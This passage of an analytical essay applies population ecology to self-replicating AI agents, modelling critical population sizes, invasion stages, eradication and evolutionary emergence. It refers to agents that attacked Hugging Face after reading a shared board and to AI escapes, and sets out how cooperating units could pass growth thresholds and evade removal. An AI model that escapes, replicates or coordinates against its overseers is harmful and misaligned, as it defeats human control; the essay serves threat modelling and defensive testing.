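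METR's transcripts lack a comparison group. They cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how often agents with the same model and the same impossible tasks would have attacked Hugging Face without it. Researchers could test this by repeating the episode in a sealed network with a stand-in target, letting a random half of the agents read the board and isolating the rest. If both halves attacked equally often, contagion would not have increased the attacks. Researchers could then vary the model and the tasks among the isolated agents to measure how much these shared inputs affect the attack rate.

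Timing would help distinguish contagion from independent discovery in the records that already exist. Agents that discover a behavior independently should do so at various points after they start, whereas agents that pick it up from a post should do so in clusters soon after the post, whenever they started. METR traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them and estimated when those agents acted. Researchers could use such records to build lineages like those in *Share-Borne AI Virus* and estimate R and k for a real incident. They could also test whether one exposure was enough by counting how many different agents' posts each participant had read before it joined.

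## Cooperation and the smallest population that can grow

Premise 3 of the threshold argument is that R does not depend on the number of units. This was already false when hosts ran short and when a cleanup team reached its limit. Cooperation between units also makes it false, and this is a more serious problem for safety tests because a small group can die out in every test even though a larger one would grow.

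### Weak and strong Allee effects

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. Ecologists now use "Allee effect" to mean that growth per individual rises with population size. A weak Allee effect only slows the growth of small populations, while a strong one makes a population shrink below a critical size and grow above it.

Bark beetles are a close parallel to AI units attacking a host together. Kausrud, Grégoire and colleagues (2011), in *Trees Wanted—Dead or Alive!*, note that fewer than a dozen of the more than 5,800 described species kill healthy trees. A healthy tree seals the beetles' entrance holes with resin, so a few attackers usually fail. But beetles boring into a tree release scents that attract others, and enough beetles can exhaust its defenses. *Dispersal variability and associated population-level consequences in tree-killing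 bark beetles* simulates trees that each take between 30 and 200 beetles to overcome.

Small beetle populations therefore live mostly on dead or weakened trees, while large ones can also use healthy trees. In Kausrud and colleagues' model, a storm that fells many trees can make a small population large enough to use healthy ones. A newly published software flaw could do the same for an AI by temporarily giving it many computers that are easy to break into.

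The rate at which members are removed from a population helps determine whether an Allee effect is weak or strong. *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* models microbes that feed one another in a tank with a constant outflow. Their cooperation alone produces a weak Allee effect, but a faster outflow can make it strong, because small populations then lose members faster than they replace them.

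### Crawley and Tanaka's model

Crawley and Tanaka divide time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt to add units. Let ℓ be the fraction of units lost per interval. (They write μ for this fraction, but here μ already means the daily removal rate.) Let κ be the average number of units that a successful attempt adds per existing member.

When every unit works alone, as in the simplest version of the model described earlier, the break-even success chance is ℓ/κ for any population size.

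If the units instead make one joint attempt, it succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN units. The expected change per interval is then

N × (κp(N) − ℓ)

and R is κp(N)/ℓ. If p(N) rises with N, R does too, so R can pass 1 simply because there are more units.

To find how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Three assumptions lead to their formula:

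- Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a fixed number, B, because each path branches into B new ones on average.
- Each extra step of depth turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes.
- N units do N times as much useful work as one unit, because they explore different branches and share what they find.

Suppose B is 10. A population ten times as large can then search one step deeper, which removes a fixed fraction of its failures. A hundredfold increase buys two steps. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of the population size:

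p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success chance measured in a test with N_ref units, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much a larger group helps. With β at 0.035, a group ten times as large fails about 8% less often.

The critical population size is the N at which p(N) equals ℓ/κ:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − ℓ/κ))^(1/β)

This has a solution only if κ is greater than ℓ. Otherwise, the population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

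In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, ℓ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 units. The same formula gives R at other sizes:

| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

A laboratory that tested 16 units would correctly measure an R of 0.5, but if it applied the threshold argument, it would wrongly predict that 1,000 units would die out. But growth just above the critical size is slow. If κ is 1, a population of 1,000 units is expected to grow by only about 2% per interval.

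In this example, removal creates the threshold. The formula, extended to a single unit, gives a success chance of about 0.8%. If ℓ/κ were below 0.8%, a population of any size would be expected to grow, and the Allee effect would be weak.

### How sensitive the critical size is

Small changes to the inputs move the critical size a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
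| None | 463 |
| β doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| β halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| ℓ/κ rises from 0.20 to 0.25 | 2,900 |
| p_ref rises from 0.10 to 0.15 | 90 |

The cause is the exponent 1/β, which is about 29 in the example. Failures have to fall by only a ninth, from 90% to 80%, but each doubling of the population cuts them by just 2.4%, so the population has to double almost five times.

Defenders could benefit from this sensitivity, because raising the loss rate by a quarter would make the critical size six times as large. But a new model that succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10% would reduce it to a fifth. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to re-estimate the critical size for every new generation of models.

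### Typical growth when all units succeed or fail together

Crawley and Tanaka's equation describes the expected population, which can differ greatly from the typical one. The calculation in this subsection is new and does not come from their paper.

In the joint model, one attempt decides the result for every unit. Typical growth therefore depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, as in the earlier case where R varied for the whole population at once. If κ is 1 and ℓ is 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

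At a success chance of 20%, the expected population stays level. But 20 intervals typically include four successes and 16 failures, which multiply the population by 1.8⁴ × 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.30. A typical population therefore loses about 70% of its units, while a few with unusually many successes grow enough to keep the average level.

For typical growth, the success chance p has to satisfy

p × ln 1.8 + (1 − p) × ln 0.8 > 0

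so p must be above about 0.275 instead of 0.20. In the example, the population reaches that success chance at about 7,800 units, 17 times the published critical size. Between 463 and 7,800 units, the expected population grows but a typical one shrinks. Four successes in a row would still carry 1,000 units past 7,800, so a population in this range is not safe, only less likely to take off than the expected growth suggests.

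This correction depends on how much each success adds. If κ is 0.1 and ℓ is 0.02, the ratio ℓ/κ is still 0.20, but the population changes in smaller steps. Typical growth then needs a success chance of only 0.208, and the critical size is about 615. The correction is therefore largest for an AI that grows through rare, large break-ins.

### Do successes help every unit?

The model assumes that a success lets every unit add others. This is plausible if the units find a password or software flaw that opens many machines at once, but less so if each machine needs its own attack, as in the main runs of the Toronto worm experiment.

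Units that share successes may not need to cooperate during the search. If 27 units each had an independent 0.8% chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time. If that unit then shared the way in with the others, the critical size would be about 27 instead of 463. The figure of 463 is realistic only if extra units mostly repeat one another's failures, which copies of the same model may well do.

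*s$^3$* (2026) compares agents that communicate while searching with agents that search independently. Both did better in larger groups, but the agents that communicated reached a high success rate in smaller ones. Six of them nearly matched eight agents trained to work alone. When the task was to combine information scattered among the agents, every method struggled with a group of sixteen.

A discovery can also outlast the group that made it. One overlooked copy of the Toronto worm restarted the spread because it still had the network's passwords. Crawley and Tanaka's formula does not capture this effect. It makes success depend on the current number of units, so it predicts that a population below the critical size will keep shrinking. Reducing an AI's population below its critical size would therefore not reliably stop it unless defenders also made its discoveries useless.

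Shared records make this problem worse. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish their findings in a common store and never wait for a particular agent. If an agent drops out, the others can still use its published findings, and it can resume from the group's progress if it returns.

### Do additions and losses keep pace with the population?

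The assumption that a success adds units in proportion to N matters even more than β. Suppose doubling the population raises the number of units a success adds by 74% instead of 100%, so that additions grow as N^0.8. With the example's other values, R peaks at about 0.54 near 80 units and then falls. No population can grow, whatever its size, because a larger population's higher success rate doesn't make up for each success adding fewer units per existing unit.

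A shortage of hosts could easily cause such a shortfall. *Biological Barriers to Forest Pest Invasions* describes a similar shortage for mountain pine beetles, which need a threshold number of attackers to overcome a tree but, at larger scales, have trouble finding trees that other beetles haven't filled. An AI could similarly need many units to break into a company and then find only a few machines there that can run its model.

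The model also assumes that the fraction of units lost, ℓ, stays constant. Larger populations send more traffic and are easier to notice, which would raise ℓ and could cancel the gains from cooperation. Limited cleanup capacity would lower ℓ as the population grows and, as in the earlier example, creates a size threshold even without cooperation. An AI could have both kinds of threshold at once.

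Units must also be able to reach one another. In *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar*, Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011) studied an insect whose females can't fly and attract males by scent. Where moths are sparse, many females never mate. The researchers found that a population's survival depended on the area it covered as well as its density, because moths that stray over the edge of a small patch contribute nothing to its growth. In most places where traps caught moths, a population needed to cover between 1 and 100 square kilometers to have an even chance of lasting another year.

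A population of 1,000 AI units on one network could be above the critical size of 463, but if it were split into ten groups of 100 with no contact between them, every group would be below it. Blocking communication between units could therefore make a population shrink without anyone having to remove units. It wouldn't help against units that already have everything they need to replicate.

### Coordination costs

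Larger groups also spend more effort on messages, duplicate work and checking. Crawley and Tanaka repeat their example with three kinds of coordination cost:

| Effect of adding units | Result |
|---|---|
| Useful work grows as N^0.72 instead of N | Critical size rises to about 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off, on a scale of 1,500 units | Critical size rises to about 550, but no population can grow if β is below about 0.026 |
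| Useful work peaks at 1,500 units and then falls | Population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 units |

The last case would limit an AI's growth without any action by defenders, but only if the units couldn't avoid interfering with each other. They could avoid it by splitting into separate groups or leaving some units idle, and useful work would then level off instead of falling.

If researchers measure β directly from success rates at different group sizes, the measured value already includes losses of the first kind, so those losses need no separate correction. The other two kinds are harder to detect. Tests with 16 units would look almost the same whether useful work kept growing with group size or peaked at 1,500 units.

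### What more agents achieve in practice

The best evidence on agent numbers comes from ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares one agent with four on three benchmarks, including SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known flaw. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research project, gave groups of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing programs without internet access. In the table, β is a new calculation from the first and last results:

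| Task | Agents | Score | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (exploits) | 1 to 4 | 71.2% to 74.3% | 0.08 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 1 to 4 | 90.4% to 92.2% | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 1 to 4 | 88.8% to 91.9% | 0.23 |
| Rebuilding five programs | 1 to 128 | 19.3% to 28.8% | 0.03 |
| Rebuilding pandoc, a document converter | 1 to 1,024 | 33.9% to 55.1% | 0.06 |

More agents helped in every row, and the example's β of 0.035 is near the low end. But the gains on pandoc slowed, with the first 128 agents raising the score by 17 percentage points and the next 896 adding only four. Those scores also give partial credit for the share of software tests passed, whereas a replication attempt that completes only half its steps adds no units.

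Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for one, four and sixteen agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the example's other values unchanged, this range of β gives a critical size between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit uses three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that their formula is not obviously wrong.

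Other studies found that adding agents can reduce performance. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a single GPT-5-mini agent solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs. A medium-sized team solved 47, but the largest team solved only 39.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations. On average, using a team changed performance by −0.3%. Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which they could divide among members, and up to 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

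Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. That is the right way to test whether coordination itself helps, but an AI that adds a unit usually gains that unit's computing power too, so their average result probably understates how much a growing population benefits from its size. The differences they found between tasks are more useful here. Cooperation would probably help an AI more with searching many machines for a way in, which is easy to divide, than with installing a model on one of them, which is a sequence of dependent steps.

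Much larger groups have worked together on mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved this problem about fluid motion had around 10,000 agents running at once. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem in about 50 hours. These results show that large groups can do valuable work, but not how much their size contributed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that nobody tried the Navier–Stokes problem with a single agent. Researchers also moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups, which an uncontrolled population would have to do for itself.

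No published experiment has measured how the chance of successful replication changes with the number of cooperating units. The Toronto worm experiment comes closest, and it shows no Allee effect in its normal runs, since new copies per unit fell as the population grew. But single agents could often exploit the flaws on the experiment's small network, and cooperation should matter most where single agents usually fail, as lone beetles do on healthy trees.

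### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose two changes to safety testing. The first, ecological red teaming, is to measure κ, ℓ and how a population's success at hacking or escaping changes with its size, all in a controlled environment. The second, population pacing, is to increase the number of deployed agents gradually and keep it below the estimated critical size. They note that OpenAI has deployed about 10,000 agents together, while its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16.

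Small tests could detect an Allee effect but would leave the threshold very uncertain. If the example's values are true and a laboratory tests groups of 16 and 64 units, the success rate would rise from 10% in the smaller groups to 14.3% in the larger ones. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 900 attempts at each size. Even then, the 95% range for β would run from about 0.01 to 0.06, and the corresponding critical sizes would range from about 115 units to more than a million.

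If the larger group had 1,024 units instead of 64, the same number of attempts would narrow the range to between roughly 220 and 1,750 units. Developers therefore have good reason to test groups near the size they plan to deploy, although 900 attempts by 1,024 agents would be expensive. They could reduce the cost by measuring how group size affects each of the replication steps that fail most often.

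A sealed test can't determine κ and ℓ, because they depend on the hosts and defenders outside the test. A developer could instead calculate the critical size for a range of plausible values and limit deployments to the smallest one. With ℓ/κ between 0.15 and 0.25 and the example's other values, that limit would be about 80 units, far fewer than companies already run.

Large tests are also risky, since the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident began with agents in a closed test. A test population should therefore have no route to outside machines or shared services, and the people running it should be able to stop every unit at once.

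## Introduced species and what they show about establishment, delay and eradication

People have moved thousands of species, by accident or on purpose, to places where they had never lived. Most introduced populations die out within a few generations, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, but some last and a few spread across continents. Ecologists therefore have many outcomes to compare, whereas AI researchers have very few recorded escapes.

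### From transport to spread

Ecologists commonly divide an invasion into four stages, and a species can fail at any of them:

| Stage | What happens | What often prevents it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | The species leaves its native range | Oceans and mountains | Weights or an agent's files leave the developer's systems |
| Introduction | It lives free in the new place | Cages and quarantine | A unit starts running |
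| Establishment | Births make up for deaths | Bad weather, predators, lack of food or mates | New units make up for removals |
| Spread | It reaches further places | Lack of routes or suitable habitat | Units start lasting populations in other organizations |

People can carry a species past a barrier that it couldn't cross alone. The Altai mountains are at the edge of the native range of the harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*. *Ten years of invasion* describes how the ladybird spread worldwide after people exported it to eat crop pests. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights completes the transport stage for the model. A downloaded model on somebody's laptop is like a caged bird, which has been through transport but not introduction.

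Establishment is the hardest stage to recognize. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* counted a bird species as established in Taiwan if observers had recorded young leaving the nest at least once. One brood doesn't show that births make up for deaths, just as one successful copy doesn't show that an AI can sustain itself. Researchers would have to follow several generations of copies, while copies were being removed at the normal rate, to show that it can.

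### Founders and separate introductions

Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn propose in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* that propagule pressure is a key reason why some populations establish themselves and others fail. Propagule pressure, or introduction effort, combines the number of separate introductions with the number of founders in each.

The branching-process formula for n founders, 1 − qⁿ, helps explain this. If each founder's line has a 98% chance of dying out (q = 0.98), ten founders establish a population 18% of the time and a hundred do so 87% of the time.

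*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of plants and animals and found that more founders improved the chance of establishment in every subset of the data. In 11 experimental studies, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders, so the paper recommends keeping releases below 10 individuals.

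The formula predicts a steeper rise than these experiments found. With q at 0.98, going from 10 founders to 100 multiplies the odds of establishment by 29. Founders released together share the same weather and predators, so they often fail together, which would make the rise less steep. Differences between releases of the same size could also make it less steep.

A study that tests too narrow a range of founder numbers can miss their effect on establishment. Moulton and Cropper reported that the number of founders made no difference to the success of bird introductions. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* reanalyzed their data and found a strong effect. One of Moulton and Cropper's analyses had covered only groups of 2 to 10 birds, which rarely succeeded whatever their exact size. A laboratory that compared one AI founder with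 five could miss the effect for the same reason.

According to *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, extra founders mainly protect a population against chance deaths, while extra introductions mainly protect it against bad conditions. Suppose conditions suit an AI 60% of the time, and a single founder has a 20% chance of starting a lasting population when they do and no chance when they don't. Ten founders that escape together succeed with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 54%. Ten founders that escape separately, each under independent conditions, succeed with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%.

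*Strength in size not numbers* (Sinclair and Arnott) concludes that in sexually reproducing populations, the size of each introduction matters more than the number of introductions. An AI can copy itself without a partner, so many small escapes are probably more dangerous than one escape of the same total size. A single large escape could be more dangerous if copies have to cooperate to replicate, as in a strong Allee effect.

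The mechanism behind introduction effort also applies to AI, because the formula requires only founders that can multiply or disappear. To use the formula, developers would have to record the date, number of units and outcome of every escape, including those that ended within minutes.

### The tens rule

In the 1990s the ecologist Mark Williamson popularized the tens rule, by which about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes invasive.

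Later data mostly contradict the tens rule. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, analyzed 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates and 50% of vertebrates passed each step. At those rates, about 6 out of 100 plant or invertebrate species would pass two steps and become invasive, compared with 25 out of 100 vertebrate species. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, had also found that about 50% of vertebrates passed each step.

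Invasion rates also vary by location. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the US climate research center NE CASC, summarizes a study of more than 12,000 plant species. On average, between 17% and 25% of established foreign plants became invasive, but the figure was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some continental mainlands.

The ecologist Daniel Simberloff and co-authors object that tests of the tens rule are inadequate because many failed introductions go unrecorded. If 10 of 100 introduced species establish themselves, and observers record all 10 successes but only 30 of the 90 failures, the records show a success rate of 25% instead of the true 10% that the rule predicts.

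Records of AI escapes could be biased in either direction. A company may never report an agent that crashed an hour after escaping, which would make escapes look more successful than they are. An agent that survives on a neglected server may also go unrecorded, which would have the opposite effect, because it is harder to notice than a new bird species in a city park.

The rule's percentages are not useful for AI because they are percentages of species, and nobody has settled whether a new version of a model, or the same model with different software around it, would count as a new species.

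The US National Academies put the establishment rate at about 10% for foreign insects in general and about 33% for insects that people chose and released to control pests. A person who deliberately releases an AI can likewise choose a capable model, give it money and start it on suitable hosts. Most of the chosen insects still failed to establish, so help at the start doesn't guarantee establishment.

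### Quiet periods before growth

Many invasions begin with a lag phase, a long period in which the new population hardly seems to grow. *Projecting global shifts in the invasive potential of Bidens pilosa L* reconstructs the history of a weed that increased only gradually for about 25 years after reaching a new continent. The weed increased massively after about 75 years.

A lag can appear even if the growth rate never changes, because small populations are hard to see. In the earlier example with an R of 1.25, a surviving line that began with one unit had about 96 units on day 60. If nobody notices fewer than 100 units, defenders see nothing for two months. About 46 days later there are 1,000 units, and the growth looks like a sudden outbreak.

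In a real lag, the growth rate itself is low at first and then rises. This can happen because the species adapts, its surroundings change, or the population passes a critical size. An AI could have a real lag for similar reasons, for instance if a newly published flaw let units that had barely been replacing their losses spread to many new hosts.

Defenders can tell the two kinds of lag apart by reconstructing when each unit started and stopped. If λ and μ stayed constant, defenders only failed to notice the growth earlier. If λ rose or μ fell, they might be able to reverse the change once they find out what caused it. Both mechanisms carry over to AI, without the weed's timescales of 25 and 75 years.

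A quiet period after a cleanup can also mean either that the population is gone or that survivors have escaped detection. Biologists still disagree about whether the Mediterranean fruit flies that keep turning up in California are new arrivals or survivors of earlier eradication campaigns. With AI, investigators might be able to tell whether a newly found unit was a new arrival or a survivor from its log files and passwords, if the unit had not deleted them.

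### Hosts without defenses

A species that arrives without its usual predators, parasites and diseases may lose fewer members than it did at home. Ecologists call this enemy release. Jeschke (2012) found more support for it than for the tens rule, but also found that support for the main hypotheses of invasion biology was uneven and had declined over time.

For an AI, the enemies are the people and programs that find and remove units. Suppose a unit makes one copy every ten days. In a developer's data center, where staff shut it down after two days on average, R is 0.2. On home devices that nobody checks, it might last 20 days, which gives an R of 2. But if weak hardware slows copying to once every 40 days, R is only 0.5, even without defenses. Enemy release therefore supports premise 2 of the threshold argument only if removal slows by a larger factor than replication.

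Researchers could measure the difference in removal by placing harmless programs that resemble a unit on volunteers' machines and recording how long each one lasts. They would need separate results for well-guarded companies, small firms and homes, because an average over all of them would not show where a unit is safest.

The same mechanism applies to an AI, but its release from enemies could end much sooner than an insect's. An insect's natural enemies may take decades to follow it to a new continent, if they ever do. A security company can send a new detection rule to millions of machines within hours, though only to machines that run its software.

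### Jumps to new places

In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* recounts how the ecologist Skellam measured the area they occupied and plotted its square root against time. The points lay on a straight line, so the edge of the muskrats' range moved outward at a steady speed.

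Long-distance jumps make an invasion much faster because each one starts a new patch with its own advancing edge. A plant that covers 100 square kilometers in one round patch and advances by one kilometer a year gains about 39 square kilometers in the first year. If the same plant covers 100 round patches of one square kilometer each, it gains about 670, provided the patches don't run into each other. The weed *Bidens pilosa* made such jumps along sea trade routes, appearing first in coastal and island countries and then moving inland.

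The advancing edge is only a metaphor when applied to AI, since a server on another continent can be as easy to reach as one in the next room. Jumps to new areas do have a counterpart in jumps between organizations, because units compete for hosts within each organization. With a starting R of 2, units that already fill half of one firm's hosts only replace their losses, but ten units that reach an untouched firm can double in each generation.

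Defenders with limited staff may therefore prevent more growth by clearing a newly affected firm than by removing the same number of units from a crowded one. To set priorities this way, they would need to know when the AI reached each firm and how many free hosts remain there. They would also need to consider how likely the crowded firm is to spread the AI to other firms.

### Eradication by size of infestation

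In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn collected records of 53 weed infestations that California had tried to eradicate. The state declared success only after three years in a row without finding the weed.

| Area at the start | Eradicated | Still in progress | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
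| 0.1–1 hectares | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

At the researchers' estimate of $96 per hour of work, eradicating one of the smallest infestations cost about $6,000. The state had spent about $4 million on each of the largest without finishing. In every size class with any successes, the unfinished projects had taken more work than the successful ones, so greater effort does not explain the successes.

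These areas include all the land that workers had to search. In each of the three successful cases above 100 hectares, less than one hectare needed treatment. Clearing them still took about ten times as many hours as clearing infestations of 0.1 to 1 hectare, presumably because the plants were scattered. An AI with 50 units in 50 companies would likewise be harder to remove than one with 50 units in a single company. Defenders should record both the number of units and the number of networks they have to search.

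Eradication campaigns against other kinds of pest show a similar pattern. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, studied 173 campaigns against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 51% succeeded. The success rate was 67% for infestations smaller than about 4,900 hectares and 33% for larger ones. Among the larger infestations, the success rate was 47% if the campaign began within 11 months of detection and 15% if it began later.

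Eradication campaigns also succeeded more often when authorities banned the movement of plants or equipment that might carry the pest. With such bans, close to 90% of campaigns against smaller infestations succeeded. For AI, the nearest equivalents are blocking outgoing connections and canceling shared passwords.

Some of these differences may be exaggerated. Pluess and colleagues counted unfinished campaigns as failures, and large campaigns take longer to finish. They also used a computer search to pick the cutoffs of 4,900 hectares and 11 months, which separated successes from failures well in this dataset. Other data would probably give different cutoffs.

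### The mussels of Darwin and the fire ants of the American South

On March 27, 1999, divers found a foreign mussel at densities of up to 23,650 per square meter in a marina in Darwin, Australia, where they had seen none six months earlier. Bax and colleagues describe the response in Veitch and Clout's volume. Within five days the regional government had changed its fisheries law and closed three marinas. Over two weeks, workers added 187 tonnes of liquid bleach and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulfate to the water.

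Of 420 boats that might have carried the mussel, 197 had already left. Officials treated the mussel like an infectious disease with an incubation period of 30 days, its shortest known time to maturity. They traced the boats and the places they had visited, and their database eventually covered 743 vessels.

The campaign nearly ended too soon. By April 12 monitors could find no live mussels in the test areas, and some boats were allowed to leave. Four days later inspectors found survivors on departing boats, and the government closed the marinas again. Divers then discovered two live mussels among hundreds of thousands of dead ones. The marinas reopened on April 23, and the eradication succeeded.

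A campaign against the imported fire ant in the southeastern United States lasted 14 years, cost more than $200 million and failed. Simberloff writes in the same volume that the ant's biology made it impractical to eliminate over such a large area. The campaign probably made the invasion worse, because it killed more of the ant's natural enemies than of the ants.

The Darwin team had a small area, gates that closed it off from the sea and a poison it had tested in the smallest marina first. The fire ant campaign covered a huge area with nothing to close it off. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but each case has a plausible counterpart for AI. An outbreak inside one company is more like the marina infestation, since the company can cut its outside connections and check every machine that had contact with the affected ones, while units spread over millions of home devices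 are more like the fire ants.

The Darwin campaign also depended on fisheries officers having the legal authority to board boats and treat the pipes when owners were away. Few governments could do the same with foreign servers or the TV boxes in people's homes. Monitoring software is the counterpart of the ants' enemies, and a hurried cleanup can harm it too. If the cleanup wipes a company's machines and nobody reinstalls the software, any surviving units will be harder to find than before.

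### How much depends on biology

Success rates for introduced plants and insects can't be used to estimate an AI's chance of spreading, because they don't even transfer between groups of living things. Cary Institute's *Undesirable expatriates* reports that risk assessments commonly assumed a 1% chance that an introduced species would become invasive. That figure came from plants, and the chance for vertebrates was 25%. Applying the plant figure to vertebrates therefore gives an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 25, and applying it to software could easily produce a larger error.

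An alternative is to borrow ecology's equations and measure their inputs on AI systems. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper published in *npj Complexity*, proposes assessing AI risk with indicators derived from theoretical ecology and gives three examples, drawn from models of populations and ecosystems.

Borrowed equations still need testing, since it is uncertain how well the crowding formula fits the Toronto worm. Ecological indicators seem more useful for choosing what to measure, such as removal rates outside the developer's network, than as ready-made warnings.

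Defenders of the comparison can reply that the stages of invasion and the value of early removal don't depend on biology. The stages hold almost by definition, since nothing can spread from a place before it gets there. They are useful for identifying where an AI fails, but not for predicting how often it will fail.

Early removal saves work overall only if a large population takes more work to remove than a small one, and if enough small populations would grow when left alone. Among the California weeds, the largest infestations had taken about 680 times as many hours as the smallest successful eradications, so early removal saved work if more than one small infestation in 680 would have grown that large. This estimate leaves out the work of finding small infestations, which could be considerable.

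Removing an AI may not get steadily harder as the number of units grows, since closing one stolen account can stop many at once. The difficulty probably depends more on how many separate owners and companies have to cooperate, so delay makes removal harder most quickly when an AI is moving between organizations.

The second condition depends on R. In the example with an R of 1.25, one in five outbreaks from a single founder lasts, so removing every outbreak early takes less effort overall than waiting to see which ones last if a late cleanup takes more than five times the effort of an early one. If R is below 1, each outbreak ends by itself, and defenders would do better to find the source of the escapes. But they will rarely know R in the first days, and the units they are watching may already be starting others elsewhere.

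## Adaptation by the AI and by its defenders

Premise 4 of the threshold argument is that R stays above 1 long enough for a population to establish itself. The other half of the argument, that the AI dies out if R is below 1, assumes that R stays below 1 until the last unit is gone. Either assumption can fail because both the AI and the people fighting it can adapt during an outbreak.

### How a subcritical line can escape extinction

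In 2003 Rustom Antia and colleagues modeled how a pathogen that spreads too poorly to sustain itself among people can still cause an epidemic. Each transmission gives it a chance to mutate. If a variant with R above 1 appears before the chain of transmission ends, it may spread where the original would have died out. Epidemiologists call this evolutionary emergence.

When an AI has an R of 0.8, a founder's line averages five units in all, so it includes four replications on average. Suppose 1% of replications yield a variant that has a 50% chance of lasting. The chance of emergence is then about 4 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 2% per escape. Over 100 separate escapes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. (With constant rates the exact figures are 1.8% and 83%, because a few long lines produce several of the variants.)

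Anything that makes one escape likely tends to make more of them likely, so a hundred escapes may not be as unlikely as it sounds. Harvard Gazette's *Containment buys time but…* (2006) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch made this point about pandemic flu and concluded that containing the first outbreak would probably only delay a pandemic. For engineered microbes, according to *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms*, a US guideline accepts fewer than one escaped cell in 100 million, which may not be strict enough as people use more of these organisms. At that rate, a trillion cells could produce almost 10,000 escapes.

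Defenders therefore gain from lowering R even when it is already below 1. At an R of 0.5, a founder leads to one replication on average instead of four, and the chance of emergence over 100 escapes falls from 87% to 39%. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* compares pathogens with an R of 0.1 and 0.9, whose outbreaks average 1.1 and 10 cases. Neither can cause an epidemic without changing, but the second has 81 times as many transmissions in which to change.

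The oral polio vaccine, for example, contains a live virus designed to have an R below 1, but the virus can evolve to spread better, as *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes. Even a pathogen with a very low R may not die out if it mutates fast enough. In a simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution*, a pathogen starts with an R of 0.25 and nearly disappears, then returns once mutations have made it more than four times as fit. That simulation is an extreme case, because its mutation setting was 100 times higher than in the paper's ordinary pandemic scenario.

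### Where an AI's variants would come from

Nobody has measured what share of an AI's copies would be better at spreading, so the 1% in the example is an assumption. For model weights, the share could be close to zero, because computers copy files exactly and can check the result. A commenter on *Deconfusing AI and evolution* expects very capable AIs to prevent copying errors so well that selection would have almost no effect.

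An agent's notes, instructions and tools, by contrast, change in ordinary use and can pass to its copies. In Anthropic's test on small devices, notes from earlier copies nearly doubled the success rate at one step of replication. With improvements like that, an AI wouldn't need a rare variant to keep spreading. If R starts at 0.7 and rises by 5% each generation as the notes get better, it passes 1 in the ninth generation. Most lines would have ended by then, but if the improvement continued, about 2% of lines from a single founder would last, roughly the same as in the rare-variant example.

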